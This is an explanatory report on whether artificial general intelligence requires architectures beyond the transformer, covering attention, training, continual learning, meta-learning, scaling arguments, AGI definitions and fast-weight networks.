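# Are architectures beyond the transformer needed for general intelligence?

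## How a transformer learns, and when it stops

A transformer is a kind of neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program does its job well. Nearly all leading AI models, including OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are transformers or close relatives of them. After developers train and release such a model, its weights normally stay fixed.

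Researchers disagree about whether transformers can reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with the full range of human mental abilities. Some expect larger models and better training to be enough. Others hold that a network must also keep learning while it works, and must control that learning itself. Still others think some different part is missing. Each position depends on what a transformer computes and what can still change after its training ends.

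### One token through one block

The transformer is newer than attention, its central operation. Quanta Magazine's *Is ‘Attention’ the Essence of Intelligence?* (2026) traces attention to 2014, when Dzmitry Bahdanau, an intern in a University of Montreal laboratory, was working on English-to-French translation. In the years that followed, most designs added attention to a recurrent network, which reads a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and carries a running summary forward. Then, in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues removed the recurrence, kept the attention, and called the result the transformer.

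The base model in "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) turns each token into a vector, a list of 512 numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, because attention alone does not account for word order. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer combines information across tokens, and a feed-forward layer processes each token separately. The model was built for translation, so it had one stack that processes the source sentence and another that generates the translation. Most current language models keep only the generating stack.

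Suppose the text so far is "Paris is in", and follow the last token, "in". The attention layer multiplies the vector of every token by three matrices of weights, which gives each token a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of the query of "in" with each key (multiply matching entries, add them up) and uses the results to mix the values. For all tokens at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the formula is

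$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. Softmax turns any list of scores into positive shares that add up to one. Say that keys have length 4 and that the dot products come out as 4 for "Paris", 0 for "is" and 2 for "in" itself. Dividing by $\sqrt{4}$ leaves 2, 0 and 1, and softmax turns these into shares of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The output for "in" is therefore 67% the value of "Paris", 9% that of "is" and 24% its own. The vector at "in" now carries information about Paris. The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ is there because long keys tend to give large dot products, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that these would push softmax into a range where training hardly moves the weights.

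During training, a language model's input includes the tokens it has to predict, so each layer sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which gives that token a share of zero. Each layer also runs several attention operations side by side, eight in the 2017 base model. Each operation has its own matrices, so one can pick up grammar, for example, while another picks up the subject of the sentence. The layer joins their outputs and adds the result to the vector that came in.

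The feed-forward layer then takes the vector $x$ at "in" and computes

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\max(0,\,xW_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2$$

The feed-forward layer expands each token's 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero, and compresses the result back to 512. It applies the same weights to every token and passes no information between tokens. In the base model, it holds about 2.1 million weights per block, twice as many as the self-attention layer. After the last block, another matrix and another softmax turn the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A well-trained model should give "France" a high probability. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the whole stack again.

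Researchers call the shares 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24 "attention weights", but they are not weights in the sense used here. The model computes them afresh for each text, whereas the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values are the same for every text. So a transformer with fixed weights routes information differently depending on the text, and this is much of the case for the current design.

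Attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the comparisons. But an attention layer can process all positions of a training text at once, whereas a recurrent network has to go through them in order. Vaswani and colleagues trained their base model in twelve hours on eight graphics processors.

### From random numbers to a released model

The weights start out random. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, the model predicts each next token in an enormous amount of text. The loss, a measure of error, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token was "France", the loss is 1.39 for a probability of 0.25 and 0.69 for a probability of 0.5. The training software calculates the gradient, which is how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and moves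 every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

The step size, or learning rate, determines how little each weight changes. Vaswani and colleagues used an optimizer called Adam, which scales each weight's step by running averages of its past gradients. The overall rate follows a formula chosen by people rather than set by anything inside the network. The rate rises to about 0.0007 over the first 4,000 steps, then falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the step number.

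Reinforcement learning comes next. The model produces answers, some procedure scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, credits work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment (getting a model to do what its developers and users intend).

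After release, the weights stop changing. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the news outlet Transformer, gives the example of telling a chatbot that it did well, which has no effect on its weights. When Claude appears to remember a user, the software has saved notes in a separate database and added them to the model's input. Keeping the weights fixed also has advantages. If every conversation changed them, hostile users could train a public model to be racist. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, whom the article quotes, adds that the results of safety tests done before release might no longer hold.

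The context, meaning the text or other input that the model can attend to at one time, still changes during use, and so do the queries, keys, values and shares computed from it. Files and databases outside the model change too. But none of this carries over by itself. *Infinite-Parameter LLMs* (Hernández-Lobato, 2026) describes a conventional model as re-reading what a user has supplied on every request, and losing it when the request ends unless something outside the model has stored it. There are experimental exceptions, such as the model in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), and developers also train and release new versions.

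### Learning that fades and learning that lasts

A language model given the lines "tab → bat", "pots → stop" and "live →" will probably continue with "evil". It has picked up the rule from two examples, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, and it became widely known in 2020 through OpenAI's GPT-3. Models can also learn this way from instructions, corrections and whole manuals, as long as the material fits in the context. According to the news outlet Transformer, several models now accept one to two million tokens, and two million is about 25 novels.

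Continual learning is more demanding because a network must acquire new knowledge and skills over time while keeping the old ones. *Unlocking [CLS] Features for Continual Post-Training* describes this difficulty as a trade-off between stability and plasticity. Making a network easier to change helps it adapt but also makes it lose what it had learned.

Training a model on new material can severely damage its earlier abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers first saw it in very small networks more than 35 years ago, and *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) describes it in current language models. It happens because many skills share the same weights, and the gradient on a batch of legal documents includes no term for performance on chemistry. A training step that improves the model at law can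 therefore make it worse at chemistry.

Developers have partial remedies. They can continue training from the existing weights with a sample of older data mixed into the new, so Transformer's article goes too far when it states that updating a model means retraining it on everything it had already learned. This is still a deliberate training run, though, in which people choose the data and check the result. Developers can also leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones, a method known as low-rank adaptation, which suits modest changes better than large ones.

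### Learning how to learn

In ordinary training, people set the learning procedure in advance, and training changes only the weights. Meta-learning also trains part of the procedure. An inner loop learns each task, and an outer loop changes how the inner loop learns.

A learner with a single weight $w$ is enough to show it. Each task has its own target $a$, and the loss is $(w-a)^2$. The gradient is $2(w-a)$, so one step of size $\eta$ gives

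$$w' = w - 2\eta\,(w-a)$$

If $w$ starts at 2 and the target is $a=3$, a step with $\eta=0.1$ moves $w$ only to 2.2. With $\eta=0.5$ the formula reduces to $w'=a$, so one step reaches 3 exactly, as it would any other target.

An outer loop can find the step size. After one inner step the remaining loss is $(1-2\eta)^2(w-a)^2$, and its slope with respect to $\eta$ is $-4(1-2\eta)(w-a)^2$. On the first task, with $\eta=0.1$, the slope is −3.2, so an outer loop with a step size of 0.05 raises $\eta$ to 0.26. If $w$ is then reset to 2 and the new task has its target at 1, the slope is −1.92 and $\eta$ rises to 0.356. After ten tasks at the same distance, $\eta$ is about 0.498. The outer loop has learned a way to reach the answer quickly, rather than the answer to any of the ten tasks, and this works even for a target of 100, which never came up in training.

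There are limits to it, and the toy case shows two that matter for large networks. First, the learned step size fits one family of tasks. Change the loss to $3(w-a)^2$ and a step of 0.5 carries the learner from 2 to 5 when the target is 3, with the error doubling at every further step. If the outer loop has stopped by then, nothing corrects this. Second, learning fast does nothing for remembering. The learner that jumps from 3 to 1 in one step has lost the first target completely. The outer loop improves only what its own loss measures, and here that loss never looked back at earlier tasks. (A single weight could not hold two targets in any case; a large network has room for both, if the learning procedure uses it.)

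In standard training, engineers do much of the outer loop's work by hand when they try different learning rates and keep the ones that work best. Some researchers see in-context learning as an inner loop shaped by pre-training. Others want networks that change their own weights during use, following rules trained by an outer loop.

### Architecture is one of four things that can change

Arguments about "the transformer" often concern something else. At least four parts of an AI system can change independently, at least in principle.

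| Part | What it covers | A change to this part alone |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The structure of the network and the computation it performs | Replace some attention layers with recurrent ones |
| Learning rule | How errors turn into changes of weights | Let an outer loop set the step size |
| Objective | What training rewards | Score finished answers instead of next tokens |
| Surrounding software | Context management, notes, search, tools | Summarize a long history instead of cutting it off |

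The four overlap somewhat, since a network that computes changes to its own weights has part of the learning rule inside its architecture. But confusing them leads to mistakes, for example in interpreting results on ARC-AGI-3, a 2026 benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that a player has to work out by trial and error, without instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 13.3% on the public games. Someone could easily have mistaken this for proof that a transformer with fixed weights cannot learn from experience.

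The cause was largely the software. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the test program discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarize long histories. With the same weights, the model then scored 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later found a similar gap with a newer model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at the same reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% on the semi-private games with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserves its reasoning.

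These results can support either side. They show that a transformer can learn a lot in context as long as the context is preserved. They also show how much this learning depends on something outside the network to preserve the context, which a critic of fixed weights may take as a sign of what the network lacks.

### What would count as general intelligence

There is no accepted test for AGI. After GPT-6 Astra came out, NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that for him "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a threshold. Whether AGI needs a new architecture depends heavily on the definition.

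*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities, each worth 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% in total and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to continually learn new information. A model with full marks on the other nine abilities would score only 90%, so this definition requires lasting learning. Whether that requires a new architecture is less clear, because a transformer that kept training after release might be enough if it didn't forget too much of what it had already learned.

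ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The definition limits how much experience a system may need but doesn't specify where it must store what it learns, so in-context learning could be enough. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the game levels, but ARC Prize does not call it AGI because the games have closed rules and fixed goals. The hard cases are skills that people build over years, such as surgery, because the relevant experience may not fit into any context.

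Under another group of definitions, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) labels economic task completion, AI only has to be able to do the work that people do. It can use notes and search engines, and the model can be retrained every few months, so a new architecture is necessary only if these methods fall short. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, recalls that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University declared in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. The same article quotes Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, who expects a truly intelligent system to be far more compact and to learn from far less text.

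It also matters whether one judges the network alone or the whole product. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) favour testing the whole system, including its tools. They admit that this is a little like calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator. They deliberately assess only what a system achieves, not how it works, but they too write that a robust system should learn and retain new skills over time.

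"Needed" is ambiguous as well. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, argues that no single architectural advance can produce AGI, because intelligence also depends on such things as development, institutions and incentives. If that is right, a new architecture might be necessary but would not be enough. In a weaker sense, a new architecture is needed if transformers could reach general intelligence only at a much higher cost. A company whose model re-reads the same manual on every request pays for that reading each time, but it would pay mostly once if the network stored the manual in its weights. With a large enough saving, companies would switch designs even if transformers could do everything.

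## The view that scaling the transformer is enough

Some researchers think the transformer is good enough, and that developers now need only train bigger models on more and better data. The best-known statement of this view is *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer Gwern published in 2020, soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3. The strong form of the hypothesis is that once an architecture works at any size, developers can train ever larger networks on ever more varied tasks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all of them. Gwern attributed a weaker form to DeepMind, whose researchers expected to need a lot of compute but also thought they would have to invent the parts of a mind one at a time.

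Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote down a similar idea in 2017. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he told Dwarkesh Patel that only about seven things matter, and architecture is not among them. He listed the amount of compute, the amount of data, the data's quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two matters of numerical stability.

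Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. A model's error falls predictably as compute, data and model size grow.
2. Training on varied enough tasks turns the model into a learner that can pick up new tasks from its context.
3. Long contexts, notes and tools cover whatever learning is left.
4. A special mechanism for changing the weights during use is therefore unnecessary.

The first three steps are empirical claims that evidence could refute. The fourth is an inference, and it depends on a definition of AGI that in-context learning could satisfy, such as ARC Prize's.

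### Error falls as training grows

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's error falls with compute, data or model size. For GPT-3 and the smaller models that OpenAI trained alongside it, Gwern uses

$$L = 2.57\,C^{-0.048}$$

where $L$ is the loss and $C$ is the training compute in petaflop/s-days (one is a day's work at $10^{15}$ operations per second). GPT-3 took 3,640 of these, which gives a loss of 1.73. A thousand times more compute would give 1.24. Under this formula, ten times the compute always cuts the loss by about 10%, and halving the loss takes about 1.9 million times the compute.

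Compute has been growing very fast, so that may be less prohibitive than it sounds. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three yearly trends. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute, investment grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms get the same result from about a third of the compute. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. At that rate, a factor of 1.9 million takes a little over six years. The third trend includes improvements to the architecture, though Genewein and colleagues attribute most of it to many small changes rather than breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer. Scaling, as companies practise it, has therefore always included some changes to the design.

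Gwern argues that a model that predicted text as well as people do would have to understand about as much as they do, because most of what people would call reasoning lies in the last, tiny improvements in prediction. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits to encode each character of text, and one that uses only letter frequencies needs about 5. Vocabulary, grammar and associations between words bring this down to about 2, while people manage about 0.7. Choosing correctly between "he" and "she" for someone called Janelle saves less than 0.02 bits per character, and keeping track of whether someone in a story is still alive saves less than 0.0001.

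A smoothly falling loss curve is good evidence that training still works, but much weaker evidence that further scaling will produce general intelligence. Gwern's essay puts GPT-3's loss at half that of its predecessor, GPT-2, but the comparison mixes base-2 and natural logarithms. In the same units, the loss fell by about a quarter. The models' abilities differed much more strikingly, and Gwern admits that nobody could have predicted this from the loss curve. A more serious problem, noted in Gwern's later essay, *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), is that even GPT-2 seems to predict the next token better than people do, yet people do far better on real tasks. This may be because people are better at predicting the tokens that matter, while the loss is an average over all tokens.

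The first step would be wrong if the curve flattened while compute, data and model size all kept growing. Gwern had half expected this to happen at around 100 billion weights, but GPT-3 had 175 billion and stayed on the curve. Amodei reports the same pattern for reinforcement learning, where scores on mathematics contests rise in proportion to the logarithm of training time. He adds that Anthropic sees this on many other tasks too, but outsiders can't easily check that claim.

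### Why varied training might produce a learner

The second step depends on which solution takes a network the least space to represent. In Gwern's example of addition, a network can store tens of thousands of sums as a look-up table in the space it would need for a general procedure, so at first it memorizes. But the table grows with every new sum, so once the training data contains enough varied sums, the procedure takes less space to predict them all.

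Gwern then applies this reasoning to tasks. If the training text contains only a few kinds of task, the network can learn each one separately. If it contains a vast number that differ slightly from one passage to the next, a general method for working out the current task from the preceding text becomes easier to learn. Pre-training would then have acted as an outer loop without anyone designing it to. Something similar happened with agents trained to play video games. After training on hundreds of levels, they did well on those levels and worse on others, but after thousands they began to cope with levels they had never seen. Gwern also quotes Matthew Botvinick of DeepMind, who came to think that any system with a memory will learn to learn if reinforcement learning shapes that memory over a series of related tasks.

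Amodei saw broader training data improve generalization between GPT-1 and GPT-2. GPT-1 trained mostly on fiction, and getting better at fiction did not help it much with other text. GPT-2 trained on a broad collection of web pages and generalized much better. Amodei recalls giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression that nobody had taught it. He expects reinforcement learning to generalize better too as developers move from contest mathematics to code and then to many other tasks.

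Patel objected that this looks like a strange way to build a learner. Companies pay for custom environments where models practice using a spreadsheet or a web browser, whereas a system that learned as people do would just pick up these skills. Amodei replied that the environments are meant to give models broad training, as web pages did, not to cover every skill. He conceded that it is a real puzzle why models train on trillions of tokens when no human sees that many words, but he guessed that it probably doesn't matter. People start with a brain that evolution has already structured, while a network starts from random numbers. On his account, pre-training is somewhere between human evolution and human learning, and in-context learning is between a person's long-term and short-term learning.

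The analogy is reasonable, but it doesn't fully answer Patel. If pre-training has already played the role of evolution, each new skill should need less special training than the last. The second step would be doubtful if developers kept widening the range of tasks and models still improved only on the kinds they had practised. There is separate evidence on how well current models learn an unfamiliar job from context alone.

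### Memory and tools for the rest

Several people at or close to the leading companies have played down continual learning, though they don't all mean the same thing. The news outlet Transformer quotes Amodei as saying in August 2025 that the problem is "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. By February 2026, Amodei also doubted whether continual learning was necessary, though he said nobody knows yet. He also raised the possibility of leaving it out to make AI systems safer.

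Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, called continual learning a distraction for researchers. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, his 2025 reply to Patel, he argued that it doesn't matter for AI's current course because continued scaling would produce something indistinguishable from human learning "for free". Models already infer a lot from very little context, and he expected them to do much better with huge amounts of it. All the writing on Interconnects, for example, came to an estimated 500,000 tokens, which would fit in the context of a model available at the time. Software could search larger collections stored outside the context.

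Lambert's position is milder than it first sounds, because he thought existing models already met his definition of AGI. He also expected researchers to solve continual learning eventually, and thought this would lead to a new type of AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger whom Transformer also quotes, claimed only that models without continual learning would still transform the world, which could be true even if they never became general.

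Lambert also admitted that he knew of nobody who had thoroughly digitized the context of their own job. Unlike a newsletter's archive, much of what an experienced nurse or plumber knows has never been written down. Little time remains for Douglas's prediction to come true. In May 2026, Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* described a growing sense that continual learning is among the areas where AI is furthest behind people.

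A fair test of the third step would give a model and a person the same experience in a job. The model would also get a complete record of that experience, software that preserves the record, and a good search tool. If the person kept improving for months while the model levelled off early, memory and tools would not be enough to fill the remaining gap. If both kept improving, it would be hard to say what changing the model's weights would add, apart from lower costs.

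### The bitter lesson, and why its author disagrees

Even if context falls a little short, supporters of scaling have a historical reason not to add a special mechanism. Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, gave it in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Chess researchers had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on deep search and special hardware. Go followed the same pattern some twenty years later, and so did speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, building in human knowledge helped at first but then held back progress, and a general method that could use more computation eventually overtook it. Sutton names two such methods, search and learning.

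Sutton's essay doesn't clearly imply that scale will make a hand-designed mechanism for continual learning obsolete, though someone who accepts this history may expect it to. Sutton recommends building in "meta-methods" that can discover the world's complexity for themselves, and a network that learns how to learn is arguably one of them. Genewein and colleagues add that just giving brute-force search more compute fails in almost every realistic domain, including chess, and that the big gains came from searching more efficiently. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026), Sutton also says that AI needs fancy algorithms, as long as they scale with computation.

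Sutton doesn't think language models are enough. In the same interview he calls them a positive example of the bitter lesson, because they made it possible to use an enormous amount of computation, but also a negative one, because they depend on text that people wrote, which is finite. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, just as search overtook the chess experts. He calls training on synthetic data, which is generated by software, "a big mistake". He and his former student Khurram Javed hold that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent knows is a rough approximation that it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. A model whose weights never change cannot make this adjustment in its weights.

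A year earlier, in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton also argued that language models have no goal, so nothing in their training makes one reply right and another wrong. Patel pointed out that models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that reinforcement learning had given them the goal of getting the answer right. Sutton replied that mathematics is closer to planning with known rules, while the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned.

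Patel seems to have the stronger argument about goals, because the objection applies much more to pre-training than to a model that has gone through reinforcement learning. Patel then asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and let it learn from experience afterwards. Sutton agreed that this is possible in principle, but said that in practice people who start from human knowledge get locked into it. He admitted that he was speculating about the reason. His main remaining objections are the limited supply of human text and the fixed weights.

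### Human learning as a result of training

Supporters of scaling still have to explain why people need so much less data than transformers. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern argues that the difference may lie in how brains are trained rather than in a better architecture.

Gwern first gives several reasons to doubt what the essay calls "architecture magic". Researchers have been proposing biologically plausible learning rules since 1949, and none works better than the gradient method that artificial networks use. The human brain looks like an enlarged primate brain, with no known special part. Quite different artificial architectures also have scaling laws with similar exponents, which would be odd if a much better design were easy to find. These points give some reason for doubt, but they mostly show that nobody has found such a design yet.

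According to the alternative explanation, a network can either memorize the training data or learn a general rule. Memorizing works only if the weights have very precise values, so it corresponds to a narrow valley in the loss landscape. A general rule is simpler and tolerates more variation in the weights, so its valley is wide. Normal training settles in the nearest valley, which is usually memorization.

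A large learning rate can change this by throwing a network out of narrow valleys and letting it stay in wide ones, which is the "catapulting" in the title. The single-weight learner that overshot its target further with every step was in a narrow valley, with the loss $3(w-a)^2$ and a step size of 0.5. In a wide valley, with the loss $0.5(w-a)^2$, the same step size halves the distance to the target every time, so the learner settles.

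Gwern proposes training a very large network on a small, very diverse set of text while repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate. The network might have 100 trillion weights, compared with a guess of about one trillion for a model like GPT-4, and the text might be only about 100 million words. During training, the model would forget a lot and do badly on ordinary tests, much as children do, before it began to generalize. If this worked, a transformer or an even simpler network might learn from as little text as a person does.

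Gwern proposes a test on arithmetic that would take less compute. Researchers would pick the hardest 0.1% of problems, train small models both ways, and compare how fast the error on those problems falls with scale. If the proposal is right, the catapulted models should have a better exponent, even if they start out worse. If no training schedule improved the exponent, the idea would lose most of its appeal. The evidence so far is thin and comes mainly from small networks, some of which suddenly generalize long after memorizing their training data. Gwern rates the whole proposal "unlikely".

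Even if catapulting works, it explains only part of the human advantage, because it would change how a network trains before release but would not by itself let the network keep learning afterwards.

### Letting AI find the next architecture

Even if the transformer falls short, scaling it might be enough indirectly, provided that scaled-up transformers can design their replacement. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate used ratings by Anthropic's own models. The rise is remarkable for six months, although the estimate measures who led the work, not how important the results were.

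Genewein and colleagues trace this kind of work back to neural architecture search, in which software tries out many network designs and keeps the best. Their more recent examples include AlphaEvolve, a 2025 Google DeepMind system that uses language models to write and improve programs. It found faster ways to multiply matrices and better circuits for production chips. Multiplying matrices is most of what a transformer does, so faster methods help AI development directly, but they make the existing design more efficient rather than produce a new one.

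The case for expecting more depends largely on the number of researchers. Research usually gets harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes many years. But if AI systems become as good as human researchers, tenfold yearly growth in effective compute would multiply their number by 18 in a little over a year, at the same cost. They would still have to wait for their experiments, and a new architecture may need a large training run before anyone can tell whether it is better.

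If AI-led research is speeding up the search, algorithmic efficiency should grow clearly faster than its historical rate of about threefold a year. If Claude's share of the work kept rising without that speedup, that would count against this argument. If transformers invented a better architecture that reached AGI, both sides could say they had been right, because companies would have got there by scaling transformers, but the AGI itself would use a different architecture.

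### When scaling would fail

*From AGI to ASI* lists several conditions under which progress would stall. The paper is mainly about the path from AGI to superintelligence, but most of these conditions could apply before AGI.

The most immediate obstacle to scaling is a shortage of data. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade, and repeatedly training a model on its own unfiltered output can make the model worse. They think developers may get around the shortage with simulations, with reinforcement learning, and by training a model on the better answers it produces when given more time to compute them. Developers could also run short of money, energy or chips, or be limited by how fast data moves between chips. Governments might also deliberately slow development. These obstacles could keep developers from scaling the transformer far enough,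 but they would not show that it is the wrong architecture.

Other conditions concern what the models learn. One is an "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that a system trained on human concepts can recombine them but cannot form fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues think a current model would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity if it were trained on the same amount of text but only on science from before Newton. Nobody has run this experiment at full scale, and there is probably too little old text to do so. A second is that evaluation fails to keep up with the models' abilities. Training needs a signal of what counts as better, and once models surpass people, it becomes hard to provide one they can't exploit. Training on data collected in advance might also cause some faults. For example, a model that learns to act by reading about other people's actions may draw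 wrong conclusions about the effects of its own.

The last condition is that large pre-trained networks are not enough. Genewein and colleagues describe a fairly broad consensus that today's standard recipe, which ends with fixed weights, will not reach human-level AGI. Even so, they count continual learning and nearly unlimited context as evolutions of the recipe, because many researchers are already working on them with the largest models. They reserve "paradigm shift" for completely new architectures or ways of training, which they expect mainly if these evolutions reach a limit. Javed doubts that continual learning can be added to an existing model. He thinks developers would have to train a new model from scratch with the algorithms he and Sutton propose, so that it learned how to learn while it learned everything else.

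## The view that a network must direct its own learning

Javed's doubt belongs to a broader objection about who controls a model's learning. Engineers choose the learning rule, the data, the learning rate and when training stops. After that, no experience changes the weights. The network itself never computes which experiences should change its weights, when, or by how much. People seem to make something like this computation all the time. For example, one near miss at a junction can change a driver's habits for good, while thousands of uneventful crossings hardly change them.

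Sutton finds even the phrase "continual learning" odd. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he says learning is not a special phase, because "we always act and we learn". *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2022) makes the more practical argument that the world keeps changing after training ends, so people may have to retrain a model with fixed weights, whereas a more autonomous system would update its own program.

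The objection combines complaints that need different remedies. If a company kept training a model after release, under a rule written by engineers, the weights would no longer be frozen, but the network still wouldn't control how they changed. A network could also set its own learning rate during each task and then lose what it had learned when the task ended.

### Is the problem beyond the reach of scale?

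In *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, Bui (2025) makes the strong form of the objection, arguing that AGI cannot emerge from current neural networks "regardless of scale". In Bui's account, a learning system consists of an algorithm and a model, and in present AI the algorithm is outside the model. Once training ends, the model is a static function, so what looks like learning is sophisticated pattern matching. Making the model larger doesn't change this.

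Defenders of neural networks sometimes appeal to the universal approximation theorem, by which a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes. Bui replies that this only shows that a suitable network exists. Some possible English sentence probably describes quantum gravity perfectly, but knowing that it exists doesn't help anyone write it. This is a good reply, but it only removes an argument for neural networks.

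Bui's own argument has a weak point at each step. Whether the algorithm is "outside" depends on where one draws the boundary, since the model and the training software together certainly learn. Bui draws it around the model alone, mostly by analogy with an agent that notices and corrects its own mistakes. Bui also exempts online learning, in which a model keeps updating while it runs. This weakens the argument because developers could train an ordinary transformer online, so whether it is static is largely a decision about how to use it.

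The argument's weakest step is the inference from fixed weights to fixed abilities. A laptop's processor has fixed circuits but can run programs written after it was made. A network with fixed weights might likewise carry out new procedures that it picks up from its context. Bui accepts that transformers have a kind of memory but doesn't count using it as learning. To show that scale cannot help, Bui would have to name an ability that general intelligence requires and prove that no fixed-weight network of any size has it. The paper contains no such proof and no experiments, and Bui describes it as inconclusive and mostly theoretical.

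Bui also dismisses scaling laws, because almost any falling curve looks straight on logarithmic axes over a limited range. The objection is fair for curves fitted after the fact, but less convincing against a trend that continued to hold as models grew, as it did for GPT-3.

The paper describes present models fairly accurately as static in use and trained from outside, but it doesn't establish that this rules out AGI. As a remedy, Bui proposes making the learning mechanism part of the network, but only sketches how that might work. Other researchers have been building such networks since the early 1990s.

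### Weights that change while the network runs

Jürgen Schmidhuber's design from that time has two networks. The first has slow weights, which stay fixed after ordinary training. For each input, it computes changes to the second network's fast weights, which serve as a short-term memory of the input so far.

An ordinary recurrent network keeps its memory in a vector of activations, while a fast-weight network keeps it in a matrix (Irie and Gershman, 2025, *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*). With 1,000 units, the matrix can hold a million changing numbers, compared with 1,000 in the vector.

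It would be impractical for the slow network to output a million separate changes. Instead it outputs two vectors, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, and multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. This is the outer product, written $\otimes$. The simplest way to use it is the Hebbian rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, which adds the product to the memory:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t \otimes \phi(k_t)$$

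Here $W_t$ is the fast-weight matrix after input $t$, and the function $\phi$ makes the entries of the key positive. To read the memory, the network multiplies the matrix by a query, $y_t = W_t\,\phi(q_t)$.

Suppose the memory is a single number that starts at zero, and the key and the query are always 1. The network stores the value 2 and later the value 5 under this key. The Hebbian rule gives 0 + 2 = 2 and then 2 + 5 = 7, so the memory returns 7, which is neither stored value. If the key stands for "the capital of this country" and the capital has moved, the memory should return 5, the newer value.

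Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, replaced this with a version of the delta rule, which dates from 1960. The network first reads what the memory holds under the key, and then corrects the difference:

$$\bar v_t = W_{t-1}\,\phi(k_t)$$

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \sigma(\beta_t)\,(v_t-\bar v_t)\otimes\phi(k_t)$$

The slow network computes $\beta_t$, the key, the value and the query from the current input. The function $\sigma$ maps $\beta_t$ to a step size between 0 and 1. With a step size of 1, the memory goes from 0 to 2. When the 5 arrives, the network reads 2 and adds the error of 3, so the memory returns 5. With a step size of 0.5, the memory would go to 1 and then to 3. With a step size near 0, it would barely change.

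This is the single-weight learner from the beginning of the report, with $\sigma(\beta_t)$ in place of $2\eta$. There, an outer loop found one good step size for a whole family of tasks. Here, training produces a slow network that computes a new step size for every input, so something inside the network does set how fast it learns. (Other designs add a neuromodulatory signal, which can also reverse the direction of a change.)

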